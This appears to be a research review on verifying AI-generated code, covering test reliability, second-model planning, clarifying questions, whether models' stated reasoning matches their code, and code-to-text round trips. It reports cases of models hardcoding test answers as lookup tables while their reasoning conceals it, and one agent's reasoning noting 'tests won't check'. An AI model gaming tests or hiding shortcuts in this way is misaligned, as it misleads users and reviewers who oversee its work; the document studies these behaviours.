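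However, looser matching resolved the mismatch for only two of the 30 programs. Liu and colleagues ignored column names, converted the number types and sorted the rows, but 27 outputs still differed. One more seemed to match, but only because its output had changed between runs. All three programs with the wrong precision also contained wrong values. Some of the remaining differences may still be conventions the request left open, such as the exact wording of a label, so it is unclear how many programs a user would have accepted.

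A more serious limit is that the experiment produced no matching programs. Every pass was therefore a false pass, so the results cannot show whether the tests would have passed correct programs more often than faulty ones. The study also used one model and one main attempt per task, and the pipelines differed in several ways, including the number of calls to the model. For these reasons, Liu and colleagues call their findings diagnostic rather than causal. They also did not keep the two judges' original labels, so nobody can check how often the judges agreed on the causes of failure.

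*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software in stages, provides the missing comparison because agents completed some stages correctly. When an agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the code passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. Among attempts at the same stage, the hidden-test pass rate was 52.9% when the agent's own tests passed and 47.9% when they failed, so the agents' tests were a very weak guide to whether the code worked.

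One reason may be that models often write tests after the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models and had the models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a fresh session from the task description alone detected 25%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not remove the difference. Even the fresh sessions missed three quarters of the faults, perhaps partly because the researchers had chosen ones that were hard to find, but also because a model that misreads a request once may well misread it again.

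### A different model for the plan

Wang and colleagues found that models can write code from one another's plans, so a second model could write the plan with little extra work. The code would then be less likely to repeat the plan's misreadings. When Nogueira and colleagues simulated votes among three programs from the same model, voting achieved 27% of the improvement possible if the programs' errors were independent, compared with 44% when the programs came from different models.

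*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers instead of planners. Song planted 150 errors in 30 files of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the benefit may have come from that model's ability rather than from using two different models. A weaker outside model was no better than Claude.

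None of these experiments checked one model's code against a plan written by another. The results suggest that such a plan would catch more errors than one written by the model that wrote the code, but they don't show how many more. Some errors would remain, since agents from different companies made the same circle mistake.

### Questions to the user

If the request is incomplete, a second model can only make its own guess. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested asking the client instead. They based 100 incomplete requests on real freelance software jobs and had an AI agent play the client. The table shows the share of tasks on which the finished software passed every test.

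| Model | No questions (%) | Questions before coding (%) | Complete requirements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

The gains are large, though some probably come from details such as the expected output format, much like the column names in Liu and colleagues' tasks. Unlike a real client, the simulated client also knew all the requirements, and a second agent checked its replies. For 6.1–7.8% of requirements, depending on the model, the agent could explain the requirement correctly but wrote code that failed the corresponding tests. Comparing the explanation with the code might have caught these cases.

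A model also has to notice that something is unclear. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) let four models decide for themselves whether to ask questions. On average, the models asked only 19% of the necessary ones. The paper's method doubled this to 38%. It lists possible questions, writes programs for two plausible answers to each, and keeps a question only if the programs behave differently. In the window task, one program might return 0 when k is larger than the list and another might report an error. Running both on such an input would show that the user's answer changes the program's behavior.

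### Tests from an outside source

Liu and colleagues recommend writing tests from the stated requirements before anyone sees the code, and keeping them fixed during revision. The test data should also distinguish the right program from likely wrong ones, for example by including rows without a match or giving two price columns different values.

Tests like these are still unreliable if a model writes them alone. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote tests from a specification without seeing any code. The correct human-written program passed only 30–56% of the test suites, depending on the model. The suites also caught 13–84% of the wrong programs, although these figures come from few projects. A person therefore needs to check the expected results or take them from a source independent of the model, such as past records or an existing program.

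Official tests for programming contests are not written by the model and are much stricter, but they also miss some bugs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports that one agent audited 20,375 submissions and found bugs in 589 that the official tests had accepted. Five agents together found 906 such submissions, or 4.4%, and the true number may be higher because this counts only bugs they could prove.

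## Whether a model's stated reasoning matches the code it writes

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the code sometimes did not implement requirements in its plan, so anyone who read only the plan would have believed the program met them. The reasoning that models write before their code can mislead a reader in the same way.

### Ways to measure agreement

Suppose a model's reasoning about the window task includes the claim that the function will return 0 when k is larger than the list. The simplest test is to search the function for a comparison involving the list's length. A program can do this for thousands of functions, but it detects only the patterns its author thought of. It would miss a check written in an unusual way and might accept a comparison unrelated to k.

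Another method is to change the reasoning and see whether the code changes too. Such tests go back to two studies from 2023 that were not about code. Turpin and colleagues showed that a biased prompt could change a model's answer without the bias appearing in its explanation. Lanham and colleagues cut short, paraphrased or added mistakes to written reasoning to measure how much the answer depended on it. An edit is informative only if the answer ought to depend on the edited step. A model may also correct a planted mistake, which is desirable but looks the same as ignoring the reasoning unless the correction appears in the output.

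Researchers can also ask a person or another model to compare the reasoning with the code. In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge whether programs carried out the reasoning written with them, and two people rechecked its judgments. Test results alone had been misleading, because code with sound reasoning sometimes failed over a missing import and code with flawed reasoning sometimes passed by luck. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes a related method for repairs to existing software. The method works backwards to reconstruct the issue and compares the result with the original. It also compares the repair with the reasoning to decide whether the reasoning, the code or both need revision.

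Language models used as judges can recognise a check in any form, but they make mistakes. Fan and colleagues collected 219 pairs of better and worse reasoning about the same programming problem. GPT-4 Turbo picked the better text in 63.7% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3 in 66.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both models are old, and they judged the quality of the reasoning, not whether it matched code.

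*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven methods for detecting unfaithful reasoning, meaning stated reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. It tested them on more than 1,000 reasoning texts about logic, mathematics, facts and biology. Methods that used a language model as the judge did best overall. The better of the two had an F1 score of 68–79 on texts by Llama-3.1-8B but only 42–55 on texts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. F1 combines the share of unfaithful texts that were found with the share of flagged texts that were unfaithful. Shen and colleagues suggest that better models write more convincing false explanations. Part of the drop, though, is due to Gemini writing fewer unfaithful texts, and random guessing also scored lower on its texts (14–35, compared with 35–44 on Llama's). The benchmark's correct answers are two experts' judgements of the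 text, because nobody can observe a model's true reasoning.

### Security promises in small models' code

Mahmud and colleagues searched models' code for the checks mentioned in the models' reasoning. They tested four open code models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The models wrote C++ from 166 sections of eleven public requirements documents for systems such as a password manager and a web store. For each section, a model listed up to five functions, then wrote each one, giving three to six steps of reasoning before the code.

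Every model did this with two prompts. One began "Write C++ code", and the other began "Write secure, robust, and defensive C++ code" and recommended input validation, memory safety and safe resource handling. Everything else was the same. The second row of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| | General prompt (%) | Secure prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps about security | 7.1 | 18.1 |
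| Functions whose reasoning mentions a check | 48.7 | 67.9 |
| Code has a recognised check, when the reasoning mentions one | 33.5 | 49.9 |
| Code has a recognised check, when the reasoning mentions none | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| Functions that are stubs | 27.8 | 28.5 |

(A stub is a function that is empty, contains a placeholder, or does little more than print a message or return a fixed value. The three rows about checks leave out empty functions and those that contain only a placeholder comment.)

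Under the secure prompt, a function was three times as likely to contain a check if its reasoning mentioned one, but about half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check did not contain it. In one case, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to write a function that validates a website's HTML. Its reasoning described parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, and named libraries for both. The function contained only comments and the line `return true`, so it would accept any page.

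Much of the extra security talk seems to have come from the instruction rather than the task. Security talk rose by 9.8 percentage points for security requirements and by 11.2 points for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The reasoning also became vaguer, as the share of steps that named a specific piece of code fell from 46.5% to 38.2%.

The instruction may also have changed the code directly. The share of all functions with a recognised check rose from 22.9% to 39.2%. It would have reached only about 27% if the models had mentioned checks more often but still written them at the old rates, both when they mentioned a check and when they didn't. Most of the rise therefore came from higher rates within those two groups. The models could see the instruction while writing the code, so the added checks are not evidence that the reasoning caused them.

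The 49.9% figure could be too high or too low, because the search may have missed real checks and counted unrelated ones. Mahmud and colleagues did not compare this measure with human judgements. They did for the security keywords, which matched only 35–39% of the steps that two annotators marked as being about security. Both annotators saw a larger rise than the keywords detected. The models are also far weaker than those most developers use, and each ran only once per prompt. A larger model would be much less likely to leave a validation function empty, so these rates provide little evidence about larger models.

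### Lookup tables behind ordinary debugging talk

Reasoning can also describe a different method from the one in the code. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, produced this mismatch by training Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, to repair faulty contest programs. The prompt showed the faulty program and some tests, and the model earned a reward when its repaired program passed them. For the window task, a model could earn the reward with this function:

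```python
def largest_sum(nums, k):
    if nums == [4, 1, 2, 7] and k == 2:
        return 9
    if nums == [7, 4, 1, 2] and k == 2:
        return 11
```

The trained 4-billion-parameter models wrote many lookup tables, which store the expected answers instead of computing them. The models passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. In one published example, the model hardcoded the test inputs even though the prompt had told it not to, and its reasoning discussed general edge cases without mentioning the tests. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never revealed that the code was a lookup table.

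Jia and colleagues describe the problem in terms of the prompt P, the reasoning C and the answer A. Faithful reasoning has to meet three conditions:

```
sufficient:  H(A | C) is low
complete:    I(P; A | C) ≈ 0
necessary:   changing C changes A
```

H(A | C) measures how uncertain the answer A remains to someone who has read only the reasoning C. I(P; A | C) measures how much more that person would learn about the answer from the prompt P. If the code is a lookup table of answers to the tests in the prompt, reasoning that discusses edge cases only in general terms is not sufficient, because a reader could not predict the table from it. It is also incomplete, because it leaves out the tests that the stored answers came from. The conditions are independent, so reasoning can be necessary for an answer and still omit something in the prompt that influenced it.

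The researchers then tried to make the answer depend more on the reasoning. In this kind of training, a model writes several responses to each problem, and an update to its weights makes the rewarded ones more likely. They left the responses and rewards alone and tried four changes to the update:

| Change | What happens during the update | Lookup tables in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer cannot draw on the prompt directly, only through the reasoning | Much more often |
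| Gradient mask | The answer can draw on the prompt, but training does not strengthen that direct link | Almost never |
| CoT Gradient | Only the reasoning part of the response directly changes the weights | Much more often, and most consistently |
| FACT | Small worst-case disturbances make the prompt a less reliable source for the answer | Much more often |

With CoT Gradient, a judge model found that the reasoning revealed the shortcut in nearly all responses that used one. The gradient mask failed on code, although it had worked on an arithmetic task with hints. The 12B model showed the same pattern.

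None of the changes stopped the models from writing lookup tables. The main measure also counted a table as revealed when its code appeared in the reasoning, but a reviewer would find that same table by reading the program. Revealing reasoning would be more useful for shortcuts that are hard to see in the code, and the experiment did not include any.

The effect carried over to a kind of hint that was absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics problems and later added wrong hints. With CoT Gradient, the model followed these hints about as often as it did with ordinary training, but in about 90% of those cases its reasoning at least implicitly showed the hint's influence. With ordinary training, the reasoning showed this influence less and less as training went on.

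### Correct code after wrong reasoning

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, altered the reasoning of 12 open-weight models. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed piece of reasoning for each of 7,186 problems, 861 of them programming tasks. The researchers placed it at the start of the model's own reasoning, let the model continue, and compared the result with its normal response. They counted the model as faithful on a problem if it met three conditions:

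- The reasoning and answer in the normal response agree.
- After the insertion, each part of the response either keeps to the position before it or names the fault that justifies a change.
- The insertion changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer.

Code scored lowest of the seven task types, at 24.2%, compared with 28.1% for mathematics and 70.2% for legal questions. Han, Lee and Do link this to silent corrections, in which a model drops the flawed reasoning and gives the right answer without saying why. A program built on a wrong step usually fails, so the model has to depart from that step, whereas a lawyer can often defend either side of a case.

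The score does not measure the share of honest reasoning. A model that openly rejects the planted mistake and returns to its original answer fails the third condition above, because neither conclusion has changed. For code, the researchers judged the answer by whether the program passed the public tests, so an implementation error after sound reasoning could count as a contradiction. They also left out problems on which the model's own reasoning had already reached the same conclusion as the flawed text. On most of the remaining problems, the model had reasoned to a different conclusion, so it may not have needed the inserted text.

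Somov and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed one value in a model's trace of a short Python function. The table shows how often the model's answer matched its own trace, and how often it also matched the edited one:

| Model | Matches its own trace (%) | Also follows the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66 | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 74 | 16 |
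| Llama-3.1-70B | 60 | 43 |

The largest Qwen model agreed with its own trace most often but followed few of the edits. It could probably work out the answer from the function, so it had little need for the trace. Ignoring the edits was also reasonable, since the researchers had not told it that the trace might have been edited. However, when they told Qwen3-8B to trust the edited trace, it followed no more edits than before. The researchers had switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning, so the results may not apply to a model that reasons at length before answering.

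On a chemistry grading task, where the grade is a weighted sum of checklist entries, the strongest models lost only 6 to 13 points when the researchers edited the checklist. A model cannot easily work out the grade without adding up the entries.

Training may affect how closely models follow their stated reasoning. Han, Lee and Do compared versions of two 7B models across all seven types of task. Adding reinforcement learning to a version trained on worked examples lowered the faithfulness score from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo 3. The rewards in this kind of training mostly depend on the format and the final answer, so they do not penalize a model when its reasoning and answer disagree.

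### Sound and flawed reasoning in practice

Experiments that alter a model's reasoning show what the model can ignore, but not how often its unaltered reasoning accompanies working code. In *Are They All Good?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,023 pairs of reasoning and code by OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The tasks were functions from real Python projects and requests for new features. People with programming experience judged whether each piece of reasoning was sound, and the code was checked by running tests.

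| | Code passed | Code failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 185 | 56 |
| Flawed reasoning | 25 | 757 |

Zhang and colleagues found that 56 of 241 programs with sound reasoning (23%) failed, mainly because the code did not follow the steps in the reasoning. (The paper's text gives 18.5% for this failure rate, which does not match its counts.) Of the 210 programs that passed, 25 (11.9%) came with flawed reasoning.

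Of the programs whose reasoning the annotators judged sound, 77% passed, compared with 3% of those whose reasoning they judged flawed. But the annotators could see the reference solutions and the test results. On one of the two benchmarks, they judged DeepSeek-R1's reasoning sound in all 70 cases where the code passed and flawed in all 160 where it failed. Such a perfect match suggests that the results influenced their judgements, and that a developer who has only the reasoning and the code would be less accurate at predicting whether the code works.

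Models did much worse at the same task. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, single models found between 0.6% and 24% of the flawed reasoning, depending on the model and the benchmark. Three models debating each other found between 29% and 49%, but also raised many false alarms.

### When reasoning is informative

Researchers disagree about how much these mismatches matter. One view is that written reasoning is informative when a task is too hard to do without it. A model that cannot solve a problem in one step has to write down intermediate results for later steps to use, so the text must contain some of the reasoning behind its answer. The chemistry grades fit this view, and so do the Python traces, which the larger models did not need. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) reports that coding agents reason more about program behaviour on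 harder problems, and that runs with such reasoning succeed more often.

The opposing view is that a model's stated reasoning may not record what shaped its code, even if the reasoning looks sensible and the code works. The lookup tables and silent corrections support this view. Anthropic researchers also reported in 2025 that reasoning models often use hints without mentioning them.

The two views are compatible because a hard task usually includes easy parts. A model might need to write out the method for a difficult algorithm but choose a default value or copy a familiar loop without mentioning it. Its stated reasoning would then be a good guide to the method but a poor guide to the details, where many implementation errors occur.

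The best evidence from recent models supports the more favourable view. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 runs by agents working on 100 tasks from real software projects. The agents used four open-weight models, the newest from September 2026, because companies usually do not publish the full reasoning of their commercial models. An automated system extracted every checkable claim about the task or the existing code, about 191 per run, and compared it with the evidence. At least 9.6% of the claims were false. Claims about how the existing code behaved were false more often (13.5%) than claims about what the task required (5.5%).

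The researchers then worked backwards from the 188 failed runs and traced 127 of them to false claims in the reasoning. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a function to validate the settings for a cache and claimed that the program would call it automatically. The program validated only the top-level sections of its settings, so the new function never ran. The code did what the reasoning described, so a reader who compared the two would have found no mismatch, even though the reasoning contained a false claim about the rest of the program.

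The stated reasoning sometimes also reveals deliberate shortcuts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash left an unwanted side effect in one of its patches, and its reasoning included the words "tests won't check".

To confirm the links between false claims and defects, Wang, Huang and colleagues replayed each failed run up to the point of submission, corrected one false claim and asked the agent to revise its work. The agent fixed the related defect in 89.0% of cases. This shows that the claims pointed to real defects, but not that the claims had caused them. An agent given the correct information could fix the code even if its earlier claim had been a rationalisation. Only 11.5% of the corrections made the whole task succeed. The others often failed because the code had other defects.

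False claims are much less useful as a warning before anyone knows the code is wrong. They also appeared in 96.7% of the successful runs, where the agents often discovered the mistake later or wrote code that did not depend on it. In the failed runs, only about one false claim in 26 was linked to a defect. The researchers excluded claims about the agents' own edits, so the study does not measure how often the agents misdescribed their new code in their reasoning.

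## What is kept and lost when finished code is described in words

A description of a finished program can be based on the code itself, whereas reasoning that a model writes before the code may describe a check that the code leaves out. But the description is usually less detailed than the program, and the missing details may determine whether the program works.

One way to measure this loss is a round trip. One model describes a program in words, and a second model writes a new program from that description alone. If the new program fails the tests, either the description lacked something important or the second model made a mistake.

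### Code translation through pseudocode

*Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models translate programs from one programming language to another better if they first write pseudocode for the original program, then write the new program from the pseudocode. The tasks came from 323 LeetCode problems with working solutions in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Translating every solution into the other five languages gave 9,690 tasks. Five models from 2024 made ten attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if at least one attempt passed the tests. The table shows the average share of tasks solved.

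| Method | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 92.1 | 82.9 | 62.0 |
| From pseudocode alone | 86.3 | 73.9 | 51.9 |
| From pseudocode and the original program | 92.7 | 83.6 | 63.7 |
| Five direct attempts, five from pseudocode alone | 95.8 | 88.7 | 69.5 |

Translating from pseudocode alone did worse than translating the program directly at every difficulty level, by about 6 points on easy problems and 10 on hard ones. Adding the original program to the prompt closed the gap, so the pseudocode probably lacked details that the model needed. For the same number of attempts, using both methods worked better than using either alone, because they failed on different tasks.

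The researchers also ran true round trips, in which a model rewrote each program in its original language from pseudocode alone. They compared each model's own pseudocode with pseudocode by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The results for hard problems were as follows:

| Model that wrote the new program | Own pseudocode (%) | DeepSeek-R1's pseudocode (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 73.5 | 80.5 |
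| Phi-4 | 67.4 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 58.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.3 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 38.7 | 55.7 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gained 17 points from better descriptions, so many of its failures came from its own poor pseudocode. But even with DeepSeek-R1's pseudocode, scores ranged from 55.7% to 80.5%, a spread that must come from differences in coding. A failed round trip is therefore only a rough sign that the description lost something. The scoring is also lenient, because pseudocode that leads to nine wrong programs and one right one still counts as a success.

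### What was wrong with the pseudocode

To find out what went wrong, two of the researchers examined 100 tasks on which most direct translations worked but every translation through pseudocode failed. They found three kinds of defect, sometimes more than one in the same task:

| Defect | Share of tasks | Original code | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 66% | `sum = sum+nums[i] if nums[i]<=sum else nums[i]` | sum = max(sum, sum + nums[i]) |
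| Incomplete | 27% | A variable whose type sets its precision | The same variable with no type |
| Ambiguous | 17% | `for i in 0..nums.len()` | for i from 0 to length of nums |

The incorrect pseudocode looks plausible and often gives the right result. If `sum` is 5 and the next number is 3, both versions give 8. If `sum` is 3 and the next number is 5, the original gives 5 but the pseudocode gives 8. The model could have translated this line symbol by symbol without understanding it, but explaining it required an interpretation, which could be wrong.

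In the ambiguous example, the original Rust loop stops before the length of the list, but "to" in the description could include or exclude the length. The model then wrote a Go loop that included it and ran one place past the end. Another model-written description rendered the Java expression `a+(k-1)/a-1` as "a + integer division of (k - 1) by a - 1". With a = 3 and k = 7, the Java gives 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The model took "a - 1" as the divisor, which gives 3 + 3 = 6. Showing the model the original program did not prevent such misreadings.

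These percentages apply only to clear failures. In another 100 tasks, the pseudocode versions mostly worked and the direct translations all failed. The most common reason, in 56% of these tasks, was that the pseudocode left out features specific to the original language, which had misled the model in direct translation.

Leaving a calculation out of the pseudocode can also help. One short C++ function works out how many binary digits a number n has and returns the number made of that many ones. For 8, which is 1000 in binary, it returns 1111, or 15. The function finds the number of digits by rounding log2(n) down and adding 1. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's direct translation into Rust rounded log2(n) up, so it counts three digits for 8 and returns 7. The other four models made similar mistakes. The pseudocode contained no logarithm, only the number of bits needed to represent n. Four of the five models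 wrote correct Rust from their own pseudocode.

### Descriptions of what a program does

The pseudocode in this study mostly kept the original program's steps. In *Beyond Source Code*, Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues (2026) tried descriptions that deliberately leave the steps out. They translated 300 short C programs into Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. A model first wrote a structured description of each program in nine sections, including its inputs, outputs, guarantees and error handling. The model had to describe what the code guarantees, not how it achieves it, without using code, pseudocode or variable names.

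In response to a second prompt, the model then wrote a Rust program based on the C code, the description or both. If the program failed, the model received an error report and could try again, for up to three attempts in total. The table shows how many of the 300 translations passed the tests.

| Models and descriptions | C code alone | Code and description | Description alone |
|---|---|---|---|
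| GPT-4o-mini describes and translates | 138 | 147 | 90 |
| GPT-4o-mini describes, GPT-5.2 translates | 295 | 295 | 221 |
| GPT-5.2 describes and translates | 291 | 288 | 259 |
| GPT-5.2 does both, with descriptions revised after tests | 296 | 295 | 286 |

When GPT-5.2 both wrote the descriptions and did the translating, it produced 259 working translations from the description alone, 32 fewer than from the C code. This gap is much larger than the variation between runs, since GPT-5.2's score from the C code alone, given in three of the rows, ranged only from 291 to 296. The quality of the description also mattered, as GPT-5.2 produced 38 more working translations from its own descriptions than from GPT-4o-mini's.

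Tadesse and colleagues show what one description of a C program omitted. The program calculates cube roots by Newton's method, which starts with a guess and improves it until the result is close enough. The description referred to this only as an "iterative method" and required an approximation that satisfied the stopping condition. It left out the formula and the starting guess, which was half the input. It also mentioned a designated value that ends the input, but not that this value was −1. GPT-5.2's version started from 1 and checked the condition before its first improvement, while the C program always improves the guess at least once. Both methods approach the same cube root but can stop at slightly different approximations, so the printed results can differ.

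The last row of the table comes from a procedure that uses the round trip to find such gaps. A model writes a new C program from the description alone. If this program fails the tests, a model diagnoses the difference and revises the description, for up to three rounds. In the cube root case, the revised description had to include the starting guess, the formula and the order of the steps, because the output depended on them.

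The revisions raised the number of working translations from 259 to 286, but the same tests were used to guide the revisions and to check the final programs. The descriptions may therefore have improved more for the tested cases than for others, even though the revising model received only a diagnosis in words, not the tests.

The descriptions also left the model free to change the method. Among the 285 programs that worked in all three settings, the model replaced an algorithm in 90.7% of cases when translating from the description alone, for example by calling a library's sorting function instead of copying a hand-written sort, and in 1.7% when translating from the C code. Translations from the description contained 14 "unsafe" blocks, which switch off some of Rust's memory protections, compared with 82 in translations from the code. Losing the original method is therefore partly an advantage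 when modernising old software. But someone who reads such a description to check a program learns little about how the program works or whether it will be fast enough on a large input.

### How a bug can disappear in a round trip

A successful round trip shows that a model could write a working program from the description, but not that the description was accurate. Suppose a developer asks a model to describe the faulty Rust translation of the binary-digit function, which returns 7 for the number 8 instead of 15. The model describes what the function is meant to do, using the same pseudocode as before: find the number of bits needed to represent n, and return the number with that many ones. A second model then writes a correct program from this pseudocode, and it passes every test. The round trip succeeds, but the description was false, because the original program calculates the wrong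 number of bits whenever n is a power of two.

Running the original program and the new one written from the description on the same inputs would reveal the difference. Both return 7 for 5, but for 8 one returns 7 and the other returns 15. To check a description, testers should therefore compare the new program's outputs with the original's on many inputs, as well as with the expected answers. The comparison cannot show which program is right, but any difference is worth investigating.

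The second model may also correct a mistake in the description. Given the instruction to loop "from 0 to length of nums", it may stop at the last position, which is one less than the length. The new program then works, and nobody notices that the description was ambiguous. Tadesse and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call a description "test-validated" rather than correct when its round trip succeeds. Wrong or unnecessary statements can remain in it if no test depends on them.

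Another approach is to check the description against the code item by item. Grynets, Piznak and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Code—Text—Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution*, describe a prototype from the software company EPAM Systems that does this. It first extracts facts from the code, such as names, conditions, inputs and outputs, and operations that read or write data. A model writes the description, and a validation step looks for missing facts and for assumptions the code does not support. The system then changes only the faulty passages, since rewriting the whole text could introduce new mistakes. This could catch a missing condition that a second model would have guessed, though a model that misreads a line of code can still describe it wrongly.

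### Verifiable literate programming

Fixed rules can translate code into words more reliably than a model, because they treat the same construct the same way every time. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system based on this principle, called verifiable literate programming (VLP). The name comes from literate programming, Donald Knuth's 1984 idea that people should write programs mainly for other people to read. In Knuth's system the programmer writes the explanation, whereas VLP derives it from Python code written by a language model.

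A parser first breaks the program into a tree of its parts, such as loops, conditions and assignments. Fixed rules then turn each part into an English-like sentence. A loop becomes "For each document in document_collection", followed by what happens to each document. The sentences follow a formal grammar that gives each one only one structure. The rules copy most variable names, formulas and conditions from the code unchanged.

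A translation like this would keep the mistake in the earlier window function, whose loop should run to the end of the list but stops one place early. The sentence about the loop would include the extra `- 1`, whereas a model might leave it out and write "each later number". The reader would still have to work out whether the `- 1` belongs there.

Some code, particularly calls to software libraries and small unnamed functions, is too obscure to copy and too varied for fixed rules to describe. A language model uses the library's documentation to describe this code in a short phrase, such as "create a dataframe". The rules still determine the rest of the sentence, including the inputs and where the result goes. The code-writing model may also summarise a complicated algorithm by its properties. For example, it could describe a sorting function by saying that the output is in order and contains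 the same elements as the input.

### Which bugs the documentation made visible

Before building the system, Yuan and colleagues studied how many bugs such documentation could expose. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote programs for 148 difficult, library-heavy tasks from BigCodeBench. Two experienced programmers then judged whether a reader could recognise each bug from the documentation without looking at Python-specific details.

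| Model | Bugs studied | Visible in the documentation | Not visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 191 | 156 (81.7%) | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 203 | 169 (83.3%) | 34 |

The faulty line and a few lines around it were enough to judge 86–91% of the visible bugs, depending on the model. The largest group, 44–47% of the visible bugs, came from requests that left something unspecified. For instance, a program might drop records the user wanted to keep, or return a default value where the user expected an error. The user can see the model's choice in the documentation and object to it.

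Recognizing the other bugs required knowledge of Python and its libraries. The program might call the wrong library function, misunderstand what an argument means, mishandle the returned value or cause a side effect. A reader can learn from the documentation that the program called a certain function with certain inputs, but a reader who does not know the function cannot tell whether the call does what the description suggests.

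The figures for visible bugs are probably higher than the share that ordinary users would find. The two programmers had the tests, the error messages and the code, so they knew there was a bug and could look for it in the documentation. Ordinary users would have to notice a bug without knowing whether there is one.

### Links, questions and model checking

VLP therefore directs the user to suspicious lines. A language model splits the request into small units, each with one action or condition, and the documentation is divided into similar units based on the program's structure. For each unit of the request, the system finds the three most similar units in the documentation, and a model identifies which of them actually correspond to it.

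These links help a model find possible mismatches. It looks for parts of the request that no line matches, which may be missing steps, and for lines that match nothing in the request, which may be unwanted behaviour. For instance, if the window program returns 0 when k is larger than the list's length and the request doesn't mention this, the system can ask the user whether it is intended. When a line matches part of the request, the model checks whether the operation and its values agree. The user can accept a suggested fix, keep the line or explain what they want, and a model then changes the code.

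Once the user has confirmed the documentation, a language model checks how the program uses libraries. A tool called CrossHair then uses symbolic execution to search, up to a set limit, for inputs that violate properties the user has confirmed. For the window task, a property might be that no k neighbouring numbers have a larger sum than the result. The faulty function violates this for the list 4, 1, 2, 7, and CrossHair could return that list as a counterexample for the model to use in fixing the function. If CrossHair finds no violation, the property holds within the limits of the search. The check doesn't cover anything the properties leave out. It also doesn't prove that the documentation means the same as the code, which would require a proof about the translation itself.

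### Simulated and real users

Yuan and colleagues tested VLP with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks and on tasks from 30 finance papers. Across the two models and two benchmarks, pass@1 ranged from 28.7% to 73.2% for the original code and from 65.4% to 93.5% after VLP.

A language model played the user in this test. It could only answer the system's questions and correct the highlighted lines, but it could see the reference solution, so it knew exactly what the program should do. The gains therefore show what VLP can achieve with a very well-informed user. Some of them probably come from details of the reference solution that reached the program through the answers. The researchers also gave the reference solution to the simulated users of three earlier systems, which ask questions about the request, show the user test cases or let the user edit comments. VLP did better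 than all three on BigCodeBench, so its lead there did not come only from the informed user.

Much of the benefit for GPT-5.4 came from the links. Without them, its score on the difficult BigCodeBench tasks fell from 91.9% to 72.3%. But the questions take time to answer. With GPT-5.4, VLP generated about nine questions per BigCodeBench task and 86 per finance task. Between 55% and 66% of the questions led to a change in the code, depending on the model and benchmark.

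Some requirements never came up. One task asked for a record of deleted files, and its tests required a call to Python's logging module, which the request had not mentioned. The program could write a good record without that module, and nothing in the request or the documentation would prompt a question about whether to use it.

The researchers also ran a study with eight real users, four professional programmers and four people with little programming experience. They used GPT-5.4 on eight tasks that the original code had failed, and two users tried each system on each task. VLP's pass rate was lower than with the simulated user and the same model, but higher than with the simulated user and DeepSeek. The difference may come from the harder tasks as well as the people. Users rated VLP highest for finding problems and understanding the code, but 16 sessions per system give only a rough idea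 of how well people use it.

Yuan and colleagues did not test the accuracy of the documentation separately, because fixed rules produce most of it. This is reasonable for loops and formulas but less so for library calls, which a language model describes. A phrase such as "remove duplicate rows" could be wrong for a particular call, and the user would then approve behaviour the program does not have.

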